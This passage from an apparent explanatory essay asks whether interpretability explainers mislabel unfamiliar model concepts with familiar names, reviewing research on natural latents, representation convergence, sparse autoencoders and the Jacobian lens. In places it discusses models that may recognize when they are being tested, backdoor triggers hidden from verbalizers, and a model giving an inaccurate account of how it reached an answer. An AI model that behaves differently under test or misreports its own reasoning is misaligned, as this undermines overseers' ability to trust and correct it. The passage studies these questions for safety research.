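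More evidence narrows the choice but never leaves only one concept. In the example with twenty predicates, someone who had checked a million kinds of case would still have about 10^14,623 concepts that fit perfectly. Goodman proposed that people choose by preferring predicates they have often extended to new cases, which he called entrenched. Explainers learn the same preference from human text, but a target model with a different training history may have different entrenched predicates. Researchers can distinguish two candidate concepts by testing a case that only one of them covers, but someone has to think of the less familiar candidate first.

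### Can a learner get past its starting concepts?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from the 1970s onward that nobody can learn a concept richer than the ones they start with. On Fodor's account, learning a concept means guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. To learn "grue", you have to guess its definition, so you must already be able to think the concept. Learning can give you a shorter name for a combination of old concepts, but it can't let you think anything new. Few everyday words have exact definitions in simpler terms, so Fodor concluded that most everyday concepts must be innate. This seemed to include "carburetor", which many people took as a sign that the argument contained a mistake.

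The psychologist Susan Carey gave a detailed alternative in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Infants can keep track of about three objects exactly and can estimate larger quantities roughly, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. At around two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as little more than a rhyme. Over the next year or so they work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that moving to the next word corresponds to adding one more object, and can then use the whole list to count. They learned the words before the meanings, so the list served as a set of placeholders for concepts they didn't have yet.

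Fodor replied that children couldn't notice this pattern unless they could already represent it. Lance Rips and colleagues raised a different problem in 2006. The children's evidence also fits a number system that starts over after some point, as a clock does after twelve, so something else must lead them to the usual one. This is Goodman's problem again. Carey's account describes well how children come to use exact numbers, but it leaves open how much they must start with.

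Fodor's argument gives no reason to think that an explainer couldn't acquire an alien concept. The argument applies only to learning by framing and testing guesses, and Fodor accepted that a new concept might arrive in some other way. Training changes the numbers inside a network directly, without requiring the network to state a guess. The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder doesn't even have to acquire the target's concepts, because it starts as a copy of the target and already has them.

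Fodor's limit applies better to the sentences an explainer writes. Old words with their old meanings can express only what their combinations allow. The children in Carey's account had words that didn't mean anything yet. An explainer that writes ordinary English has no words free to take on a new meaning, unless its developers add some or its training changes what existing words mean.

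## How far do the concepts inside AI models differ from ours?

An explainer can mislabel an unfamiliar concept only if the target model has one. Hewitt and colleagues assume that models do, but there are good reasons to expect a language model's concepts to resemble ours. It learned mostly from text written by people, who write about the things they distinguish. A model that keeps track of who is angry and which country a story is set in will also predict the next word better than one that doesn't.

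A model also predicts text better if it tracks details people rarely bother with, such as how many characters are left before a fixed-width line has to break. So a model trained on human text probably has most of our concepts, but it may also have others.

### When a translation is guaranteed

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world favors certain concepts, so very different minds will learn roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, the researcher most closely associated with the idea, has since worked to make it mathematically precise. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concept must be expressible in terms of another's.

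They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same two parts of the world, such as two separate regions of gas in a container. Each agent explains what the regions have in common with a latent, a quantity that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent might be temperature. The result needs three conditions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they could observe in the two regions.
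- Each agent's latent accounts for everything the regions have in common. Once you know the temperature, examining one region tells you nothing more about the other.
- Either region alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, just as a thermometer in either one would show the temperature.

Alice's latent must then be a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. Bob's latent has to account for everything the two regions have in common, including the temperature, since either region reveals it. Even if Bob's concepts are very strange, anyone who knew the value of his latent could work out the temperature from it.

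Alice can't get this guarantee without the third condition. Bob could use a complete description of either region as a latent, because once you know everything about one region, you can't learn anything more from it about the other. For Alice's latent to follow from either description, it must be possible to work it out from each region alone.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Seeing every flip in one batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the other, compared with 1 bit for complete ignorance. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

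To apply this to explainers, let Alice be the target model and Bob be humanity. If the model's concept meets the conditions, some function of our concepts captures it. But the conditions can fail. Wentworth and Lorell point out that many pairs of variables have no natural latent. People may also lack concepts that account for everything two parts of a system have in common. And a model that predicts something much better than people do doesn't assign the same probabilities as they do. The guarantee is therefore more useful for ordinary features of the world than for areas where a model knows more than we do. Even where it holds, the function may be too complicated to write down.

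### Do models converge on the same concepts?

If the world favors certain concepts, separately trained models should come to resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, even when one learns from images and another from text, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each captioned image, they listed the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

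Several papers in 2026 questioned this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher by chance. Longer activations inflate some measures of similarity even between unrelated data, and models with more layers offer more pairs to pick the best match from. They estimated these effects by shuffling the pairing of images and captions. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were close neighbors, but not on the distances between them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites this as a sign that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation.

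Even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For one pair of models, 13.5% of the ten nearest neighbors matched among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% matched among 15 million. A photo of a car may have few other cars to match in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model might pick cars in the same pose while the language model picks captions about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

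*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) argues that these studies disagree because some of their tests are stricter than others. An item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer together in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024, so two models must agree more finely to match on them. Shi and colleagues also think the correction for chance can go too far when applied to the best match among many layers. For one family of models, it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) had reported large-scale agreement based on a tree that links all the items through their shortest connections. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models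 shared just joined an item to its nearest neighbor.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence among models, and between models and the human brain, overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what models are converging toward. Two models could share a concept that no person has, so agreement between models is only indirect evidence that they resemble us.

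If a model shares our categories but divides them differently, a label naming the nearest familiar concept would get the category right and so look correct. It wouldn't convey how the model divides the category. However, the disagreements found so far don't require alien concepts. Pose and make are both familiar, and the models may differ from us only in which familiar distinctions they weight most heavily.

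### Human concepts in a chess model

Chess players have names for many strategic ideas, so researchers can look for those ideas inside a model. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They used positions that experts had labeled with six concepts, such as control of the center. For each concept, they trained a probe, which is a small classifier that learns to detect the concept from the model's activations. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy reached 85%. By layer 15 of 18, it had mostly fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give about 50%.

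The probes also did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorized openings don't help. Accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the probe. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies partly on memorized patterns and that its deeper layers drift toward "alien representations".

The evidence for alien representations is weaker than the term suggests. A probe may fail because the concept is missing or because the probe can't detect the form it takes. Two of the three kinds of probe could find a concept only if it was a single direction in an activation. The third could find more complicated patterns across all 79 tokens of a position, yet it scored lowest in nearly every test. With enough data, a more flexible probe should do at least as well, so its low scores suggest that it had too little. Its input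 for each position was about 81,000 numbers, but the whole collection of standard chess positions contained only 1,500 examples.

A concept may also disappear because the model has finished using it. Near the output, a chess model has to represent the move it will make, but it may no longer need the reasons for that move. If "control of the center" disappeared at that point, it wouldn't mean the model had replaced it with an alien concept.

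To find an alien concept, researchers would have to isolate a pattern, show that it affects the model's moves and then fail to match it to anything players know. The work on AlphaZero came closer to this, since it isolated particular concepts that grandmasters then learned. A probe score of 85% for control of the center doesn't show that the model uses that concept, because the early layers are close to the raw description of the board, and a probe might be able to work out who controls the center from that description alone.

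### The Jacobian lens

With a language model, researchers can ask more directly how much of what it represents it could put into words. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for doing this, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe in detail. It works as follows:

1. Take an activation in a middle layer and imagine changing it very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations for that token and every later one.
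2. For small changes, the effect is roughly proportional to the change, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe it.
3. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 texts. This removes most of what is peculiar to one text and keeps the activation's general effect on what the model might say.
4. Combine the averaged table with the one that the model uses to score possible next tokens. This gives one direction in the middle layer for every token in the vocabulary.

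If h is the activation, J is the averaged Jacobian and u is a token's row in the scoring table, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

score of the token = u · (J h) = (Jᵀ u) · h

The token's direction is Jᵀu. Pushing an activation in this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. The older logit lens uses u itself as the direction, which works poorly in earlier layers.

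The lens can reveal steps that a model never writes down. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

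### How much lies outside the words

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. They found that about 25 directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and measured in several ways how much of the model's representation the J-space covers.

| What they measured | Share in the J-space |
|---|---|
| Variation in the model's activations | never more than 10% |
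| Variation in the representation of a named concept | 6–7% (median) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | at most about 15% |

We can't judge how unfamiliar a concept is from the share of its variation that lies outside the J-space, so a share above 90% doesn't mean that over 90% of what a model represents is alien. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about one concept at a time, recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. About 93% of the variation lay outside the J-space, even though every concept had an ordinary name.

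The small part of the representation inside the J-space strongly affects what the model says. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. When the researchers replaced the J-space part of its choice with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing the rest of the representation put the new item there only 5% of the time.

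Familiar information can also influence a model's output from outside the J-space, the part that the lens reads. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when they asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information that guided its writing lay outside the J-space.

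Most of the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space seem to handle syntax and bookkeeping. One is active on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another on the variable in a loop that counts down. We can describe both in English, even though the Jacobian lens can't. But these descriptions come from automatic labeling, which may itself rename unfamiliar concepts as familiar ones. An odd feature could easily get a label about punctuation or formatting, and researchers would then have little reason to look at it again.

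### Why a list of tokens can't show a nameless concept

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens outputs only a ranked list of tokens. For a concept with no token of its own, that list might be a jumble, or it might contain the words for similar, familiar concepts. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some positions, and they don't know whether these come from noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they fail to recognize. They also found sparse autoencoder features that affect the next layer more strongly than the token directions do, which they take as a sign that the token directions only approximate the ones the model uses.

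The latest evidence for convergence has the same limit. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the token directions of 23 language models from five families. In late layers, the arrangements of these directions scored 0.78 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated arrangements score about 0. The models' final scoring tables alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement was already present in those tables. Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's. On words they hadn't used for fitting, the rotation kept 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map.

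Murphy and Brostow also transferred directions from text to images. They took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to the activations of a second model processing a photo of a dog. The second model then detected an elephant. This is good evidence that models arrange nameable things in similar ways. But Murphy and Brostow compared only directions for shared words and for the named classes of image classifiers, so their result doesn't show whether models also share concepts without names.

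Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens from tokens to words and phrases. To build a "template lens", they had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages. The template lens showed "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens showed only the fragment "black". They also trained a model to propose phrases without a fixed list, rewarding it when the directions for its phrases added up to something close to the activation. Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations, after a rescaling that evens out the different directions.

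*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a method that uses the top tokens as possible first words and has the target model complete each one into a phrase. It then scores each phrase by how well its representation matches the activation, regardless of how probable the phrase was. This reduces the advantage of common phrases, but an unusual phrase can only be scored if it becomes a candidate. On 2,400 prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it, the right phrase reached the top ten 36.6% of the time with the Jacobian lens, 54.5% with a variant called the R-lens, and 21.7% with the template lens.

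When Gong and colleagues themselves added the correct phrase to the list of candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases. The method is much better at recognizing a correct phrase than at generating one. Its phrases can describe some things that have no single word, such as a contradiction between two statements. But a concept that takes a paragraph to define would probably never become a candidate, so a familiar phrase would rank first instead.

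### Which systems are most exposed

Models of games and proteins are the most likely to have alien concepts. They can learn without human descriptions, and people often lack concepts that fully explain what these models predict, so the guarantee for natural latents doesn't apply. Studies of convergence provide little evidence against this. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict how actions change an environment, as a game model might. A pure chess or protein model also has no language, so a separate model has to explain its activations, and that model may never have learned the concepts it is supposed to describe.

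Long reinforcement learning probably puts less pressure on a language model to keep to the distinctions people make in writing, because it rewards a good result whichever concepts led to it. The evidence for this is thin. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Afterward, words such as "WARNING" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading a user's message about a dangerous dose of medicine. This is a familiar concept used in a new way, but the lens couldn't have shown any unfamiliar concepts.

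Extensive training may create a different problem for explainers. Gurnee and colleagues found that automatic skills largely bypass the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behavior might too if training reinforced it enough. An explainer would then have to describe something the model doesn't represent in words, even if the concept behind it was familiar.

Models trained mainly on human text are the least likely to have concepts unfamiliar to us. Their concepts probably differ from ours in the way the sentiment neuron does, by giving a familiar concept slightly different boundaries. But large language models now learn from code and scientific data as well as prose, and most also go through reinforcement learning, so the risk of unfamiliar concepts can vary within a single model. The Jacobian lens has shown a protein's biological function while Claude was reading its raw sequence, but biologists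 already had a name for that function. If Claude also represented something about the protein that biologists had never noticed, there would have been no word for the lens to output.

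## What would a nearest-concept label look like in practice?

Researchers have documented several errors that look like nearest-concept labels. In the best-documented cases, however, the concept behind the label was one that people already have, or the model had learned no concept at all. These cases still show what to look for and how easily other causes can produce similar errors.

### Labels that fail at the edges

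A feature labeled "starts with S" might respond to most S-words but skip a few for no apparent reason. A reader might then suspect that the model sorts words by some unfamiliar rule that only roughly matches the first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports this pattern in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Entry 6510 in the autoencoder's dictionary was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short".

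The model itself had no such rule. It could spell "short", and a probe could tell from its activations that the word starts with S. The missing information was in entry 1085, which is active on "short" in its various forms. This entry points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main entry, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off entry 1085 had by far the largest effect of any entry on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from entry 1085, switching off the entry no longer had a significant effect.

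They call this feature absorption and trace it to training, which rewards a sparse autoencoder for using few entries at a time. Because "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can use one fewer entry by including the letter in the entry for "short" and leaving the general S entry off. In a toy experiment with four artificial features, the autoencoder recovered them all perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the more general one developed the same kind of gap. They also found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on real language models, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

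The label "starts with S" therefore described the model's concept accurately, but not the dictionary entry. If the model's concept were unfamiliar, the model itself would treat the exceptions differently, perhaps by misspelling "short".

Researchers have since learned to measure and reduce absorption, but they haven't eliminated it. *SAEBench* (2025) made absorption a standard test for sparse autoencoders and extended the measure to cases where the main entry is only partly suppressed or several entries share the missing information. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption in two models by disrupting word co-occurrence patterns during training.

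A related problem matters more for unfamiliar concepts. An autoencoder may merge several specific concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, into a single entry for fruit. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this saves more than it costs. In their idealized model, each specific concept is the shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own, of size α. Suppose k of these concepts are present at once and each active entry costs λ. Separate entries cost λk and leave no error. A single merged entry costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. Merging is at least as cheap when

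λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

If α is 0.5, merging becomes the better option at λ = 0.5 with two fruits present and at about λ = 0.31 with five. The formula predicted the switch to merging to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings. Zhang and colleagues also held back some word families for testing. In autoencoders for the small model Pythia-160m, the structure of these families followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers.

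An unfamiliar variety of a familiar concept could be merged with the familiar one in the same way. A sparse autoencoder can in principle learn a separate feature for an unfamiliar concept, but it may instead represent the concept with a "fruit" feature before any language model tries to label it.

### One neuron, three convincing names

An older case looks more like an alien concept. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as a 1940 air battle. In those from novels, someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one of these sources could have confidently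 given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

The three patterns may not share an underlying concept, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns just as often when they ran the same test on random directions in BERT's activations. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of random sets of sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each of the study's four collections of sentences occupies its own region. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so to resemble one another, even if the direction doesn't represent a concept. The average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

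They advised testing every label on several collections of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect some neurons, because they predict one particular next token and the examples came from at least two parts of a varied collection. It also acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that is strongly active in only one kind of text. Goodfire later reported that most neurons fire in one kind of context, which suggests that BERT's neurons may be a poor guide to those in newer models.

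### Sensible labels for random networks

Random directions are a useful control because no training gave them a meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended this control to whole networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. They then labeled the features and scored the labels automatically, as researchers do for trained models.

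In many settings, especially with larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The difference between them was clearer in the smallest models. Scores fell nearly to chance in another control, where a trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each word.

Features of a random network can get accurate labels because the network preserves some of its input's structure. The same word always enters as the same list of numbers, so a feature can respond to that word even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks were usually active on one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers depended less on single tokens, which suggests they were more abstract.

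This is different from mislabeling an alien concept, because the labels correctly described when the features were active. The mistake would be to infer that the model had learned the concept in the label. So a fluent, high-scoring label is weak evidence that a model uses the familiar concept named in the label, even without considering whether an unfamiliar concept would fit better.

### A textbook method in place of the real one

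An explainer can also describe a familiar procedure that the model didn't follow. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the answer at roughly 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

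Errors of this kind are hard to notice because the answer is right and the method described would have produced it. The researchers found this one only by tracing the model's internal steps. Still, the real method can be described in two sentences, and a person could add numbers that way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a stranger method in three other language models, which represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helices. People don't usually add this way either, but human mathematics already describes the method.

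The feature for adding 6 and 9 is a better test of labeling because it has no everyday name. It is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. For example, the journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, so the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. A labeling model that saw only the citations would probably have written something like "publication years". That label would resemble a nearest-concept error, but one English sentence can correct it.

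Claude's account of the addition also came from a separate computation that ran after Claude had answered. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation uses the information that led to the answer. It may construct a plausible story from the answer alone. Reading more transcripts can't show whether the computation used that information, because when an explanation doesn't mention a cause, the computation may have ignored that cause or used it without naming it.

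The addition example may therefore show only that Claude had never learned to report its own calculations. Training seems to help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models drew on privileged access to their own internal workings on three kinds of question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion from several other studies and suggests that some failures of self-explanation come from current methods and may not be permanent.

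An explainer that reads activations could make the same mistake, and a check could count it as a success. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B answer math problems immediately, with only a number. They asked a judge whether the autoencoder's explanation mentioned a technique plausible for the problem and the answer, such as Vieta's formula, which relates an equation's solutions to its coefficients. The judge could not know which technique the model had used, so a textbook method would pass whether or not the model had followed it.

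### The right theme with the wrong particulars

Natural language autoencoders often get the subject of a text right but its details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each one against the text Opus had been reading. Some claims were about themes, such as the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. Others named an entity, such as a particular king, or gave a specific detail, such as a quotation. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details, according to figures others have quoted from this analysis. The paper confirms that themes did better than specific details, but it shows the comparison in a chart without stating the percentages, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

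Autoencoders for smaller, openly available models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four that Anthropic had released. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the explanations' claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation from an autoencoder for Qwen gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look like approximations of Grizzell.

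The same explanations were still informative. A judge that saw only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. It also correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or sentiment.

The false details may carry information. A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, describes an experiment with an autoencoder for Qwen 3.6-27B. The text supported only about 10% of the autoencoder's specific claims. The experimenter replaced the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind, such as "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", which lowered the explained variance by 0.22. Replacing the topics and styles while keeping these details lowered it by only 0.07. The reconstructor seems to rely on specific names even when they are false. A wrong name might indicate roughly what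 sort of name the text contained, much as "lack" came to stand for terse answers in the earlier experiment with a new word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. But false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, and all of these differences were noisy. The two experiments also measured different things, since swapping a name gives the reconstructor misleading information, while deleting a claim only removes information.

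These counts also include some claims that may be true of the model. A claim counts as unsupported if it isn't in the text, but an explanation can correctly report something the model represents internally and hasn't written. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without using it, and explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. This partly answers the common objection that a verbalizer may just be rewriting the nearby text, although it might sometimes guess the word from the hints.

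A singer's name is a familiar kind of thing, so none of this involves an unfamiliar concept. A nearest-concept label would be wrong about the theme itself. Trusting recurring themes, as Anthropic does, protects against invented details but wouldn't help here, because the wrong theme would probably recur wherever the unfamiliar concept was active. Rewarding an explainer for claims that match the text, as Bazzani and Mossing did, has the same limit, because "apology" matches a text that contains an apology even if the model's concept is narrower.

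### Telling it apart from its rivals

When a label seems wrong, an unfamiliar concept is only one possible reason. The explainer may have invented a detail, the feature may mix several meanings, or the explainer may be too weak to find a description that exists. Researchers can separate these possibilities by taking the following steps:

1. **Compare the explanation with the text and generate it again.** An invented detail will often contradict the text or change between attempts. A nearest-concept label should fit the text and keep coming back.

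2. **Search several kinds of text for cases where the label and the feature disagree.** These include cases where the label fits but the feature is inactive, and cases where the feature is active but the label doesn't fit. The strongest examples of a feature are a poor place to look, because the familiar concept fits those best.

3. **Try to predict new exceptions.** If a feature mixes several meanings, its cases should fall into groups with ordinary names, such as song titles and dated events, and the model should use each group differently. If it represents one unfamiliar concept, a person or a small classifier that has studied some exceptions should be able to predict others, perhaps without being able to state the rule. It is also worth checking whether another feature covers the missing cases, as entry 1085 did for "short".

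4. **Change the explainer.** Use a stronger model, more examples or human experts. If one of them finds an accurate description in ordinary words, the original explainer was too weak or stopped too soon. The case for an unfamiliar concept is better if capable explainers agree on the same familiar label and all fail on the same exceptions.

5. **Change the feature inside the model and watch the exceptions.** If the model's behavior follows the familiar concept, as when Gemma spelled "short" correctly, the gap is in the tool. If its behavior follows the feature's own boundary, the model really does draw the unfamiliar distinction. Repeating the labeling on a random network helps rule out features that merely reflect the input.

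The feature in the earlier example is active only on apologies that come before the reader has heard what went wrong. The label "apologies" passes step 1 because the text does contain an apology. Step 2 turns up apologies on which the feature is inactive, and in step 3 they all turn out to come after the bad news. In step 4, a better explainer writes "apologies that come before the bad news". The original label was a nearest-concept label, but the concept is easy to describe and isn't alien.

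The fourth step often matters most, because current explainers miss many things that have ordinary names. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the period in which a book was written, and the age group of a blog's author. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better when it read the autoencoder's explanations of its activations than when it read the text. Its activations contained information about all three properties that it couldn't or wouldn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could infer the three properties far more accurately from the text alone. Researchers who relied on Qwen's answers might have mistaken a familiar property for one that Qwen couldn't express.

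Some familiar information may be hard for any verbalizer to express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. The trigger might be an ordinary phrase, but a model may be unable to say what it is even when other methods can detect it.

These steps can show that a concept is familiar, but they can't prove that it is unfamiliar, because someone may still find a description that works. It is also hard to tell a mixed feature from an unfamiliar concept, since cases that look unrelated to us might belong together for the model. The best evidence that they do would be that the model uses them all in the same way and that we can predict the exceptions.

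### Has anyone confirmed a case?

No one appears to have published a confirmed case of an explainer giving an alien concept a familiar name. Confirming one would require a concept that researchers had isolated without relying on the explainer, evidence that the model uses it, and a familiar label that fails in a consistent way. The AlphaZero concepts don't qualify, because no explainer had tried to name them.

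The closest candidate for a nearest-concept label may be the "evaluation awareness" in the descriptions Anthropic's autoencoders produced for Claude Opus 4.6. It appeared less often when the test prompts were more realistic, but the same might have happened if the model was responding to contrived text rather than recognizing a test. Šekrst and Geld add that the model might only have represented the format of a benchmark.

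Some of the explanations that counted as awareness fit this interpretation well. One described the text only as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, and another mentioned the conventions of a multiple-choice benchmark in Hausa or Yoruba. A model could recognize either format when a real user pastes in a practice question. In a sample of 50 real coding conversations, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations, so it can also respond to evaluation as a topic.

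Another experiment is harder to explain by format alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the readings rose and fell as expected. They built that direction by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't. But pushing toward it might still have strengthened the topic of testing without making the model believe it was being tested. To separate these possibilities more directly, researchers could, for example, have real users ask benchmark-style questions and hide tests inside ordinary requests.

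The label "believes it is being tested" may be wrong, but the alternatives proposed so far are also familiar concepts: an artificial prompt, a benchmark format, or the topic of evaluation. If one of these is right, the label names the wrong human concept, and better evidence could correct it.

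## Can an explainer be trained out of its inherited vocabulary?

Training moves an explainer toward outputs that score well, so it can replace familiar names with better descriptions only if the score favors those descriptions. Researchers mainly use two kinds of score. They score an activation oracle by comparing its answers with answers they already have, and a natural language autoencoder by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from its explanation.

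### Training on answers someone already has

To teach an oracle to name a concept, a trainer needs activations that contain the concept and a correct description of it. This is easy for tone or sentiment, because the trainer can choose a text and say what is in it. If nobody has the concept, the trainer can't tell which activations contain it or write the description, and a trainer who could write an accurate one would no longer need a better explainer for that concept.

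Trainers can hope that an oracle trained on a million known answers will generalize to concepts that appear in none of them. Oracles have generalized this way to secret words, but those were ordinary English words. The questions also limit what an oracle can reveal, since "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" already contains a human concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10%.

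Experiments can supply some training answers that people don't know. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes training explainers to predict how a target model's output would change if one of its activations were replaced with one from a different prompt. For example, an explainer might predict whether the model would still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France" after receiving an activation from a prompt about Rome. Nobody has to understand the activation to check the prediction, so this training could work for alien concepts too. But the explainer would learn only to predict a concept's effects, and a reader would have to work out the concept from many predictions.

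The same researchers trained explainers to label features, using automatically generated labels as the correct answers. The trained explainers' labels predicted where features were active slightly better than the original labels did, with an average correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.43. The researchers attribute this to noise in the original labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, so an explainer can produce better labels than the ones it was trained on. If the original labels consistently gave unfamiliar concepts familiar names, those mistakes wouldn't cancel out, and the explainer would learn them.

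### Translating a model or guessing what people would say

An explainer can also do perfectly in training and still fail on cases that people can't judge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera in the vault will show after a series of actions. If a thief tampers with the camera, the video may look fine, but the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly. Researchers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

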